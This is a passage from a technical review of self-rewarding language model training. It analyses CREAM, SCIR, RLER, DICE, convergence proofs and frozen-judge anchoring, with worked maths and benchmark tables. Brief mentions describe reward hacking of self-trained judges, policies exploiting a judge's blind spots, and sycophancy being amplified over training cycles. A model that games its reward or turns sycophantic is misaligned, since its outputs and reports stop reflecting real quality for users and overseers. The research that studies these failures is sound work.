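With $\beta$ at 1, the gap doubles each round. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and the first round opens a gap of 0.1 between them, a split of 52.5% to 47.5%. Since $s$ starts at zero, this first gap has to come from outside labels or chance. After the sixth round the gap is $0.1\times 2^5$, or 3.2, and the split is 96% to 4%. A frozen judge that also opened a gap of 0.1 in the first round would have reached a gap of 0.6 and a split of 65% to 35%. No information about quality has entered the loop since the first round, so it amplifies the initial 0.1 by the same amount whether that gap reflected a real difference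 or noise.

The doubling depends on measuring the reward from the starting policy. Chen and colleagues' DICE compares only the last two policies and multiplies their log-ratio by $\beta$. If the next round keeps the same $\beta$ and takes the current policy as its reference, an ideal round repeats the previous round's change. The gap then grows by 0.1 a round, as it would under a frozen judge, but the loop is repeating its first step without checking it.

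Ordinary DPO labels weaken the result further. If the label always goes to the answer with the higher reward, a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 3.2 produce the same label. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so the gap need not grow geometrically. Each round still favours whatever earlier rounds favoured, so the policy keeps moving in the same direction. These hard labels can make the early rounds worse, because a gap too small to be meaningful counts as much as a large one.

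Labels sampled at random in the right proportions would preserve the size of the reward gap between two answers. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) sets out the Bradley–Terry model for log-ratio rewards. Under this model, a gap of 0.1 gives the favoured answer a 52.5% chance of winning, and a gap of 3.2 gives it 96%. Over many pairs, DPO could recover the gap from how often each answer wins, and the geometric growth would return.

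### What the convergence proof guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that repeated self-rewarding is stable and can overcome a poor starting model. The reward is the policy's own log-probability, $r_t=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, with no reference model's log-probability subtracted, and each round uses the current policy as its reference.

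The ideal case follows the same recursion. The next policy is $\pi_t\exp(\log\pi_t/\beta)$, which is $\pi_t$ raised to the power $1+1/\beta$, so after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{(1+1/\beta)^T}$$

Raising probabilities to a power and rescaling sharpens them without changing their order. The table shows a prompt with three possible answers and $\beta = 1$.

| Ideal rounds | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
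|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 97% | 3% | 0% |

Accuracy on this prompt rises from 50% to 97% if A is correct and falls from 40% to 3% if B is correct. Averaged over many prompts, accuracy moves toward the share of prompts on which the starting model's most likely answer was right. The loop can improve a model whose most likely answer is usually right, but it never changes which answer is most likely.

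The formal results on how fast this sharpening happens with limited data use a condition number $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability the starting model gives its most likely answer. $\kappa_0$ is 2 if the model always gives its top answer half the probability, and it is large if the model spreads probability over many answers. If each token in the most likely 100-token answer has a probability of at most 0.9, $\kappa_0$ is at least about 38,000. For a single round with $n$ samples, Fu and colleagues prove that there are hard cases where any algorithm fails with probability of at least about $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models in the class. Failure means the new model gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less.

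The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. It assumes that the model class contains the ideal update. Two constants also enter the bound: $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's policy gives its top answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest lead, in log-probability, of a top answer over the runner-up. Both must be positive. Let $P_T$ be the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. With $\beta$ no larger than about $1/\sqrt n$, and up to logarithmic factors, the theorem bounds this share by the sum of a fixed term $u$ and a shrinking term $v_T$, divided by $\gamma\delta\sqrt n$:

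$$P_T\;\lesssim\;\frac{u+v_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad u=c^{-1/2},\qquad v_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The left side of the bound measures how often the final model lacks confidence in itself. Neither side depends on correct answers or human preferences, so a model that confidently gave a wrong answer to every prompt would satisfy the guarantee perfectly. The paper acknowledges that early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference" and describes a later stage of efficient learning, but the bound for that stage measures the same self-confidence.

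Strictly, then, the theorem guarantees neither true quality nor agreement with the starting model. Agreement follows in the ideal case, because sharpening keeps the starting model's order. With finite data the top answer could change, and nothing in the theorem favours a change for the better. The required $\beta$ also puts the loop in an extreme regime. With 10,000 samples a round, $\beta$ would be around 0.01, and one ideal round would raise every probability to roughly the 100th power. (The paper's objective writes the penalty as $1/\beta$, but its training loss uses $\beta$ in the sense used here, which is the one that fits the theorem.)

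The claim about poor starting models is also weaker than it looks. The term $v_T$ carries the influence of $\kappa_0$ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$ and $v_T$ can't exceed $u$. Going from one round to infinitely many therefore cuts the bound by at most half. A starting model with low confidence still weakens the guarantee by lowering $c$. A companion theorem gives the same kind of bound for a simple class of models linear in fixed features, and Fu and colleagues leave the extension to full language models open.

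### Votes that reward confident mistakes

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) measured self-confirmation during training. Its main case is a reward based on agreement. The policy writes a group of answers to a question. A hard vote gives 1 to answers that match the most common one and 0 to the rest, while a soft vote gives each answer the share of the group that agrees with it. Both rewards are rough estimates of the policy's own probabilities.

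They separate three properties of such a reward. *Noise* is the average distance between the reward and the answer key's 0 or 1. *Asymmetry* compares the ratio of underestimation to overestimation with the ratio that random errors would produce, and a negative value means that the reward overestimates correctness. *Self-bias* measures how closely the reward follows the one that the policy's own answers would give. It is 1, the maximum, by definition when a single policy votes on its own answers.

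Suppose that 10 of 16 answers share one mistake, 4 are right and 2 share another mistake. A hard vote rewards the ten answers that share the first mistake and gives the four right ones nothing, so its noise is 14/16, or 0.88. A soft vote gives each of the ten 0.63 and each of the four 0.25, and its noise is 0.59. If the ten had been right, the hard vote would have had no noise. Confidence therefore improves the reward's accuracy when the policy is right but reduces it when the policy is wrong.

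Tan and colleagues compared the effects of over-rewarding and under-rewarding answers by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic with an answer key whose rewards they had deliberately corrupted. With the total noise held constant, the model did worse when more of the errors were rewards that were too high. Their explanation is that under-rewarding a right answer weakens the push toward it, while over-rewarding a wrong one pushes the policy toward a mistake.

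They then ran the hard vote and used the answer key to correct only some of its errors. Without corrections, the model reached 57.6% accuracy. Rewarding every right answer the vote had rejected raised this to 74.8%. Removing the reward from 30% of the wrong answers the vote had accepted worked about as well (75.4%), and removing it from all of them gave 96.0%. This second experiment exaggerates the difference per error, because a wrong majority is at least as large as the group of right answers it outvotes, so wrongly accepted answers outnumber wrongly rejected ones. But the size of the effect makes sense under GRPO. When a group has a wrong majority, removing the reward from the wrong answers leaves every answer with a reward of 0, so the group no longer affects training. Correcting only the rejected right answers leaves the wrong ones rewarded alongside them.

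The table gives results for the arithmetic model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model, averaged over six benchmarks. "Any right" is the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts for arithmetic, or 8 for maths. INTUITOR is an earlier method that rewards the policy's own confidence, and RLER is the fix that Tan and colleagues propose.

| Reward | Arithmetic: average accuracy | Arithmetic: any right | Maths: average accuracy | Maths: any right |
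|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5% | 89.2% | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Answer key | 93.2% | 95.5% | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Prompted self-judge | 48.3% | 70.6% | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Hard vote | 57.4% | 60.2% | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Soft vote | 56.9% | 62.6% | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| INTUITOR | 60.4% | 61.5% | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| RLER, two policies | 69.2% | 72.2% | 37.5% | 52.8% |

The arithmetic columns show the sharpening that the ideal case predicts. Before training, the model found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 89.2% of problems. After training on the hard vote, it did so on only 60.2%, barely more than its average accuracy of 57.4%, so its attempts had become nearly identical. Average accuracy rose by 16 points because the most common answer was often right. But on over a quarter of the problems, the model no longer found the right answer even occasionally, so later rewards had no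 correct attempts to reinforce.

The prompted self-judge had the least consistent results. It helped on arithmetic but left the maths model performing well below its untrained level. Its rewards followed the policy's confidence less closely overall, but still followed it closely on wrong answers.

RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards) trains two or more policies that begin as copies of one model but learn from different parts of the question set. Every policy answers every question, and the method pools their answers in one vote. The reward gives more weight to the hard vote when the policies agree and to the soft vote when they don't. The method also drops some answers from training when the majority looks unreliable, and it merges the policies into one model at the end. On the maths benchmarks, RLER scored 37.5%, compared with 35.3% for the best rival without an answer key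 and 38.9% for training with the answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, RLER led that rival by only 0.3 points.

Most of the benefit seems to come from pooling the votes. In the arithmetic runs, one policy reached 57.4%, a plain hard vote across several policies reached 67.6%, and the full method with four policies reached 71.5%. The three-judge panel in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* failed, but its judges all scored an answer they were shown. RLER's policies write their own answers before the method compares them, much like the judge that had to commit first. The policies still share a starting model, so a mistake that most of them inherit will win the vote. This probably explains part of the 22-point gap between the full method and the answer key on arithmetic.

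### How often repetition amplifies a tendency

Training a model on its own output doesn't always strengthen its tendencies. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (an idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and then trained each generation on text written by the one before. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

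Supervised training on chat answers mostly left the traits unchanged or weakened them. Training on free-form documents amplified them in 12 of 270 runs. The amplification did not replicate reliably. When the researchers repeated two of the chat runs with new random seeds, superstitious optimism grew in none of ten repeats and sycophancy grew in five of ten. Models with amplified traits also tended to become incoherent, and one replied almost entirely in emojis.

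These results apply only loosely to loops with a judge. Each supervised cycle started again from the original model and trained it to copy the previous model's answers without ranking them, so a trait survived only as far as the copying preserved it.

The DPO experiments are much closer. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. No judge was used, but the labels contain the same information as the log-ratio reward. Given one answer from each model, the probability that a particular answer came from the latest model is $\sigma$ of its $s$ minus the other answer's $s$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with $s$ as the reward, so an ideal cycle that starts from the latest model and uses it as the reference multiplies $s$ by $1+1/\beta$. Each label is binary, but the label probabilities preserve the size of the gap in $s$.

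In this setup, traits reliably grew over the cycles across a wide range of settings, and in some runs reached an extreme. The models stayed mostly coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. In the ideal case they would have kept growing, because with the original model as the reference, $s$ would be divided by $\beta$ in each cycle. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, one of the values in the experiments, that is a tenfold increase. Real training evidently stops far short of the optimum, and restarting discards the progress from earlier cycles.

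The finding that amplification is unusual therefore applies to copying, and the one experiment that resembles an intrinsic self-judge supports the recursion's direction but not its speed. Neither result covers loops with a prompted self-judge. In those loops, a trait grows only if the judge gives higher scores to answers that show it, and a judge with the same trait might reward or penalise it. Roe and colleagues also used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait. They consider sycophancy a likely candidate for amplification in continual training because people tend to reward it, and a self-judge trained in the same way could share that preference.

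## Consistency regularisation across training rounds

A developer without outside labels to verify a judge's verdicts can still check whether those verdicts change between training rounds. If this round's judge and last round's judge rank two answers in opposite orders, then either one judge is wrong or the answers are too close to call, and in both cases the label deserves less trust. Consistency regularisation measures the *consistency rate*, the share of answer pairs that the two judges rank the same way, and weakens the labels during training when the rate is low.

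Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, built the best-known version of consistency regularisation for models of about 7 billion parameters, where plain self-rewarding brought small gains that soon reversed. They attribute this to overconfident labels. DPO needs a winner and a loser even when two answers are equally good, so the judge's choice can be close to arbitrary. Training then treats that choice as certain, and the next round's judge inherits it.

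### From two rankings to a softer label

CREAM begins with supervised training on about 3,400 human-annotated examples, which turns the starting model $\pi_0$ into the first policy $\pi_1$. In round $t$, the policy $\pi_t$ writes five answers to each prompt, and an intrinsic reward, $\log\pi_t-\log\pi_0$, ranks them. The previous policy then ranks the same five answers by $\log\pi_{t-1}-\log\pi_0$. (A grading prompt worked badly at this size. With one, the plain loop's average accuracy with Llama-3 fell from 80.24% to 77.62% in a single round.)

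Kendall's $\tau$, the measure that URPO uses as a reward, compares the two rankings. CREAM converts it to $C=(\tau+1)/2$, which equals the consistency rate when there are no ties, and averages $C$ over all prompts. The answers that the current policy ranks first and last become the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, and the policy trains on the pair in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

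Suppose the current policy ranks five answers A, B, C, D, E and the previous one ranks them B, A, D, E, C. Five answers make ten pairs, and the two rankings disagree on three of them (A and B, C and D, C and E). So $\tau$ is $(7-3)/10$, or 0.4, and the consistency rate is 0.7. Let $m$ be the preference margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The loss is then

$$-0.7\log\sigma(m)-0.3\log\sigma(-m)$$

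With a soft label of 0.7, the cross-entropy loss has slope $\sigma(m)-0.7$ in the preference margin $m$, so it is lowest at $m=\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. With an ordinary label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Under the soft label, a margin of 3 gives a higher loss (0.95) than a margin of 0 (0.69), where the model has no preference.

The margin includes the factor $\beta$, which was 0.1 in the experiments, so 0.85 corresponds to a gap of 8.5 between the two log-ratios. Training can plausibly reach this limit, because over a 200-token answer it amounts to raising each token's probability by about 4%. The softer label also shrinks the first gradient. When the policy starts a round identical to its reference model, the gradient from a pair is $\tau$ times what an ordinary label would give, or 40% in this example.

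Wang, He and colleagues derive this loss by adding a penalty to DPO that is smallest when the model has no preference between the two answers. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the exact value of $C$ is $(1+\lambda)/(1+2\lambda)$, which never falls below one half. CREAM approximates this as $1-\lambda$, with $\lambda = (1-\tau)/2$. The approximation is rough in the example (0.70 against an exact 0.81). When $\tau$ is negative, it falls below one half, and the loss then favours the answer that the judge ranked last.

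This may have happened in the first round. The starting model's log-ratio against itself is zero for every answer, so CREAM ranks by its plain log-probability instead. That compares two different quantities, since a plain log-probability tends to favour short answers and a log-ratio needn't. The paper gives 0.73 for this stage in one table and 0.39 in another, and doesn't reconcile them. Its discussion describes 0.39 as the initial rate and as acceptable because it is well above zero. But the neutral value is 0.5, and at 0.39 the loss is lowest at a margin of −0.45, so the model is trained to prefer the worse-ranked answer. If CREAM did train at that value, its first-round gain came from mostly reversed labels, which the noisy-label explanation doesn't cover.

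### Results over several rounds

The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks: three of science questions, one about social situations and one of school maths. M1 is the model after supervised training, and each later model has had one more round of preference training. The frozen external judge is InternLM2, a separately trained reward model. The researchers also used the correct answers to the benchmark training questions to improve its rewards, and they intended it as an upper bound.

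| Starting model | Judge | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Plain self-judge | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| Llama-3 | CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |
| Llama-3 | Frozen external | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2 | Plain self-judge | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2 | CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 | – | – | – |
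| Llama-2 | Frozen external | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 | – | – | – |

CREAM's clearest benefit is preventing collapse. On Llama-3, the plain loop lost more than 12 points between M2 and M6, while CREAM peaked at M4 and then lost less than one point. The same group found a similar gap on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which started at 55.41. After two preference rounds, it fell to 49.33 with the plain loop and rose to 57.46 with CREAM. A Llama-3 base model with only light supervised training started at 34.52 and reached 35.55 with the plain loop and 42.67 with CREAM.

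It is less clear whether CREAM improves a model much, as opposed to protecting it. On Llama-2, CREAM gained about one point over supervised training, while the external judge gained ten. On Llama-3, it finished 1.25 points ahead of the external judge at M3, but the external judge's policy had scored 83.09 one round earlier and then lost nearly five points on maths alone. Comparing the best model from each run reduces the gap to about half a point, and CREAM had two extra rounds in that comparison.

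The training also used prompts from all five benchmarks, without their answers. The scores therefore measure improvement on familiar kinds of question with definite answers, and are weak evidence about open-ended requests. The evidence on open-ended requests comes from comparisons graded by GPT-4o, in which CREAM beat the plain loop.

### Consistency as measured

Wang, He and colleagues also measured how well each Llama-3 model's rankings matched those of the model before it.

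| Models compared | Loop | Consistency rate | Kendall's $\tau$ | Same best and worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 and M1 | Plain | 0.39 | −0.22 | 3% |
| M2 and M1 | CREAM | 0.73 | 0.46 | 19% |
| M3 and M2 | Plain | 0.46 | −0.08 | 12% |
| M3 and M2 | CREAM | 0.92 | 0.84 | 59% |

Two unrelated rankings of five answers would agree on half the pairs on average and choose the same best and worst answers 5% of the time. The plain loop's judge is therefore hardly related to its predecessor. This failure differs from the self-confirming recursion, which never changes the order of the answers. At this model size and with these settings, the plain loop seems to fail because its judge's rankings keep changing from one round to the next.

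CREAM's higher consistency rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the rise would occur even if the softer labels did not improve quality. A loss with a finite optimum changes the policy less, and a policy that has changed less ranks answers much as it did before.

### One rate for every pair

CREAM averages $C$ over the whole dataset before using it, so a pair on which both judges strongly agree gets the same weight as one on which they conflict. The argument for the method, however, is about doubtful pairs. Wang, He and colleagues write that it focuses on pairs with high consistency, and they illustrate it with a single pair on which two rounds of the same model disagree.

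The example training command in the *CREAM* repository, published by Raibows on GitHub, uses one consistency rate $C$ for the whole set, though the code also offers one rate per sample. In their appendix, Wang, He and colleagues describe the loss as a form of label smoothing, which replaces a classifier's target of 1 with something like 0.9 to keep the model from becoming too certain. With a single $C$ per round, the loss is only label smoothing, and $C$ sets how much smoothing each round gets.

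They also tested the version that matches the motivation, in which each prompt has its own rate. It reached 82.24 at M3, better than the plain loop's 80.71 but worse than the 83.37 from the single average. They attribute the lower score to noisier per-prompt estimates, which is reasonable, since a $\tau$ computed from five answers can take only eleven values. Another problem is that the policy trains on only one of the ten pairs, the best answer against the worst, while $\tau$ counts all ten. In the example above, both rankings place A above E, so the judges agree about the pair used in training, but its label is softened because they disagree about the middle of the list.

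If a constant is all that matters, a developer should be able to choose it by hand. Wang, He and colleagues searched over 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and reached only 81.29 at M3 on Llama-3. This is hard to explain, because the rates they report for CREAM are 0.73 and 0.92, and 0.7 followed by 0.9 would be almost the same training. Perhaps the search used one value for both rounds, or perhaps a difference of two points is within the range of chance. The paper reports one score per setting and no spread across runs.

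Another of their controls gives a rough idea of that spread. They multiplied the plain DPO loss by 0.25, 0.5 and 1, expecting this to act like a smaller learning rate, and got 81.29, 80.62 and 80.99 at M2. But they trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant should change very little. The three runs are closer to repeats, and they differ by 0.7 points. CREAM's lead over the plain loop at M2 is also 0.7 points. Its lead of 2.7 at M3 is more convincing, and the 14 points at M6 can't be chance of this kind. (The control also can't rule out that a gentler plain loop would have done as well, because it probably wasn't gentler.)

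The evidence supports the claim that softening every label keeps a small self-judging model from collapsing over five rounds. But there is little evidence that measuring consistency is the right way to decide how much to soften the labels.

### Consistency and accuracy

CREAM does not correct a mistake that the judge repeats in every round. If the judge always ranks longer answers higher, its rankings match from one round to the next, so $\tau$ and $C$ are both 1 and CREAM's loss becomes ordinary DPO. The self-confirming recursion is the extreme case because it preserves the order of the log-ratios that CREAM compares. In an ideal self-confirming loop, CREAM would apply no correction after the first round.

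CREAM can also make the opposite error. A judge that has learned to correct the previous round's mistakes will disagree with the previous judge, so CREAM gives its preferences less weight even though they have improved.

How much agreement says about accuracy depends on whether the judges' errors coincide. Take two judges that are right on a share $a_1$ and $a_2$ of pairs and agree on a share $A$. The pairs both get right exceed the pairs both get wrong by $a_1+a_2-1$, and the two groups add up to $A$, so among the pairs on which they agree, the share they get right is

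$$\frac{A+a_1+a_2-1}{2A}$$

Suppose both judges are right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those, so agreement is a useful filter. If they agree on 92% of pairs, CREAM's rate at M3, they are right on only 72% of those, two points better than either judge alone.

The 70% figure comes from Wang, He and colleagues, who tested how often the judges picked the better of two answers, both on RewardBench and on the models' own answers with known labels. Overall accuracy didn't exceed 70%, though CREAM did better than the plain loop. A label with a 70% chance of being right justifies a margin of 0.85, but a consistency rate of 0.92 sets the target at 2.44, so by M3 the method was probably allowing a good deal of the overconfidence it was meant to prevent.

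After the first round, the current policy has just trained on labels that the previous one supplied, so the two are poorly suited to checking each other's judgements. Wang, He and colleagues note this training link as reassurance that $C$ will rarely approach zero, but it is also a reason to expect a high $C$ whether or not the labels were good.

The CREAM paper also tested a comparison judge with different training. The policy's own ranking still determined the winner and loser, but an external reward model supplied the second ranking used to compute $C$. After one round, the average on Llama-2 was 50.16, against 48.83 with the previous model as comparison. On Llama-3 it was 81.58 against 81.72. When the same external judge chose the winners itself, Llama-2 reached 58.86. On Llama-2, then, an accurate external judge added about one point when used to decide how much to trust the labels,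 and about ten when used to choose them. This makes sense because a consistency rate above one half can weaken a wrong label but can't reverse it.

The paper's convergence theorem doesn't help here. It covers the loop without the consistency term and shows that the loss never rises from one step to the next, because each round's labels are the ones the current model already fits best. Like the guarantee Fu and colleagues prove, it concerns the model's agreement with itself.

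### Two readings of one model

A developer would learn more from agreement between the two judges if they used different methods. A self-judging model already has two such judges, its prompted and intrinsic rewards. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compares them within the same round, using a method called SCIR (self-consistent internal rewards).

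The researchers first ran the ordinary prompted loop on Mistral-7B and compared the model's prompted verdicts with its log-ratio against a reference model. The two disagreed on 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of new pairs in the three rounds, about as often as two random judges would. If the two methods' errors are independent, they can agree half the time only if at least one is guessing. On RewardBench, the prompted judge was right about half the time, compared with about 60% for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B.

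The model's prompted judgments and its log-ratio also disagreed on about half of the pairs it had just trained on. The log-ratio should reproduce the training labels, so the researchers conclude that the prompted judge had reversed many of its own verdicts after one round of training. They acknowledge that some reversals may have been improvements.

SCIR replaces the fixed labels with ones computed at every training step. For each pair of answers, it computes two probabilities that the first answer is better, one from the log-ratio and one from the prompted judge, with the judge's averaged over two wordings of the prompt and both orders of presentation. The pair enters DPO only if the two agree. When either puts more than 70% on one answer, a second loss trains the other towards it. For example, if the log-ratio gives the first answer 80% and the prompted judge gives it 60%, the loss trains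 the judge towards 80% but doesn't train the log-ratio towards 60%. A further term rewards confident predictions, so that the two can't satisfy the loss by both predicting 50%.

In response to disagreement, CREAM makes the policy less confident in every label, while SCIR discards the disputed pairs and makes the model more confident in the rest.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 over three training rounds starting from Mistral-7B. The external judge is Skywork-Reward, a published reward model.

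| Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Answer length after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted self-judge | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 | 1,192 |
| Log-ratio self-judge | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 | 1,390 |
| Frozen external judge | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 | 1,291 |
| SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 | 1,941 |

SCIR had a large lead of nine points over the external judge, and it also scored higher on MT-Bench (6.18 against 5.80 out of 10). On the instruction-tuned Mistral, SCIR rose from 22.06 to 35.02 while the prompted self-judge ended at 24.01, but that comparison did not include an external judge. Accuracy on school maths and general knowledge hardly changed in any run. SCIR's answers doubled in length, and the correction for length may not remove all of the advantage this gives.

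The loops differed in more than consistency. SCIR's judge learned to compare two answers, using 2,000 examples built on a public preference dataset. The prompted baseline learned to score one answer at a time, using scores written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. SCIR refreshed its labels at every step, while the baselines did so once a round. The external judge learned from other models' answers and, unlike the external judge in the CREAM comparison, had no task labels to help it.

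### What the agreement inside SCIR can show

An ablation gives some idea of how much consistency contributes. The researchers started from the SCIR model after round 2, which scored 18.49 on AlpacaEval 2, and repeated round 3 with one component removed at a time. The full method reached 24.92. The score was 22.69 without the loss that pulls the readings together and 22.43 without the step that labels and filters pairs during training. Removing the extra prompt wordings, the length correction or an adjustment to the reference model lowered the full method's score by 1.1 to 1.5 points. No single component accounts for half of the round's 6.4-point gain, and the benchmark has only 805 prompts, so each score has a margin of error of about three points. The components may substitute for one another, so that removing any one of them does little. Alternatively, most of the gain may come from something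 every variant shared, such as judging two answers side by side.

The direct evidence for agreement as a filter is better. On RewardBench, pairs on which the readings agreed had more accurate labels than either reading gave alone, both for the plain loop and for SCIR. This is expected from the formula above. Two independent readings that are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of pairs and are right on 69% of those. If one reading is random, the labels on agreed pairs are only as accurate as the other reading alone, so the filter discards data without improving accuracy.

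But SCIR trains the readings to agree, and each training step makes their agreement less informative. The readings share one set of weights, so they probably already share many blind spots. The consistency loss then passes any confident error from one reading to the other, and the confidence term reinforces it. After enough rounds, their agreement could be no more informative than agreement between CREAM's consecutive checkpoints. This hadn't happened within three rounds. On the instruction-tuned model, accuracy on the agreed pairs rose with each round under SCIR and fell under the plain loop. However, this accuracy was measured on RewardBench, which contains other models' answers, and exploitation would appear on the policy's own answers.

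### Later evidence on the same failure

SCIR's baselines also provide a partial check on CREAM's. The log-ratio self-judge in the table is close to the plain loop that Wang, He and colleagues saw collapse, yet on Mistral-7B it improved from 10.66 to 14.15 without any regularisation and with no loss on maths. The SCIR experiments used a different benchmark and starting model, and half CREAM's learning rate. So the collapse depends on the setting, and the lower learning rate may be one reason for the difference.

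In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues apply consistency to training the judge. They propose a way for judges that write out their verdicts to train themselves without human labels, because they found earlier self-training of such judges often unstable and open to reward hacking.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) offers a different explanation of why the plain loop stops working. Over successive rounds, the preferred and rejected answers become more alike, as do the model's internal representations of them. The DPO gradient depends on the difference between the two answers, so it shrinks towards zero and learning stops. CREAM also starts from pairs that are too similar, but its explanation is that the policy learns too much from them, not too little. If the gradient is already shrinking, CREAM's softer labels would weaken it further. A vanishing gradient fits the several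 self-rewarding runs that level off, but it fits the Llama-3 run less well, since a model that has stopped learning shouldn't lose 12 points of accuracy.

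## Anchoring the judge or the data to earlier checkpoints

CREAM compares its judge with the checkpoint from the previous round, so that reference changes along with the policy. An anchor changes less or stays fixed. Developers have tied self-judging loops to earlier models in four ways, which are easy to confuse because the same old checkpoint can be used in all four.

An earlier checkpoint can grade the answers in every round, as a frozen self-judge. It can limit how far a changing judge drifts, if the judge updates more slowly than the policy or returns to its old weights from time to time. It can generate answers that training compares with the policy's. Or it can be the reference model in a penalty on how far the policy moves, like the KL term in GRPO.

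| Role of the earlier model | Failure it limits | Failure it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Grades every round with frozen weights | Judge drift | Blind spots that the policy can exploit |
| Holds back the judge through slow updates or resets | Fast feedback between the policy and its judge | Slow drift |
| Writes answers for comparison | Preferred and rejected answers growing alike | Errors in the judge's verdicts |
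| Serves as the reference in a distance penalty | Large moves away from the reference, including collapse onto one answer | Small moves in the wrong direction |

### A frozen copy of the starting policy as judge

*When Models Judge Themselves* uses the first of these anchors, with a weak version of the distance penalty. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that reads both images and text, trains without an answer key on maths problems with diagrams. It writes eight answers to each question, and each answer's initial reward is the soft vote, the share of the eight that reach the same result. A copy of the starting policy, frozen for the whole run, then grades each answer from 0 to 1, with up to 0.5 for the final answer, 0.3 for the reasoning and 0.2 for the use of the diagram.

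The grade $s$ only adjusts the vote. The method multiplies the vote by a factor $g(s)$, which with the settings in the paper is

$$g(s)=1+0.2\,\sigma(s-0.95)-0.2\,\sigma(0.40-s)$$

The researchers chose not to use $s$ itself as the reward because the judge's scores aren't comparable from one question to another. A few high-scoring answers could dominate an update and shift the policy quickly, amplifying the judge's errors until the policy settled on whatever the judge scores highest. GRPO subtracts the group average, but this doesn't remove differences in spread. A question with scores from 0.1 to 0.9 still moves the policy more than one with scores from 0.6 to 0.7, unless the method also divides by the spread.

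The judge's influence is tightly limited. The factor is 0.94 for a grade of 0 and 1.03 for a grade of 1, so it is only about 10% higher for the best grade than for the worst. With eight answers, the closest two unequal vote counts can be is four to three, a ratio of 1.33, so the judge can't lift a less common result above a more common one. It can break ties and favour better reasoning among answers that reach the same result. This doesn't fit well with the paper's motivating example, where the most common answer is wrong and the judge is supposed to help.

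The measured effect of adding the judge is nevertheless large. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks of visual maths.

| Reward | MathVision | DynaMath | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 20.3 | 22.65 |
| Hard vote | 27.5 | 21.4 | 24.45 |
| Hard vote and judge | 28.4 | 22.7 | 25.55 |
| Soft vote | 25.2 | 20.5 | 22.85 |
| Soft vote and judge | 30.1 | 23.7 | 26.90 |
| Judge's score alone | 27.3 | 21.1 | 24.20 |
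| Full method | 30.9 | 24.2 | 27.55 |

(The full method also turns the combined rewards of each group into a probability distribution, which makes the update less abrupt.)

The judge added 4 points to the soft vote and 1 point to the hard vote. Four points is a lot for an adjustment of a few per cent. Ties may be common on hard questions, where the eight answers can all differ and the judge alone decides their order, but the reward differences in such a group would be tiny. Chance may also contribute, since the MathVision test has 304 problems and the full method's gain over the untrained model is about 18 of them. DynaMath, which is much larger with 5,010 variants of 501 problems, also shows gains, but smaller ones.

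Training on the judge's score alone did about as well as the hard vote, but it was unstable and made the answers noticeably longer, which supports keeping the raw score out of the reward. Over five benchmarks, the full method raised the average from 34.6 to 37.9 when it trained on one set of geometry problems, compared with 37.7 for GRPO with the correct answers and 35.4 for the hard vote. On two other training sets, it scored 0.5 and 0.7 points below GRPO with the correct answers.

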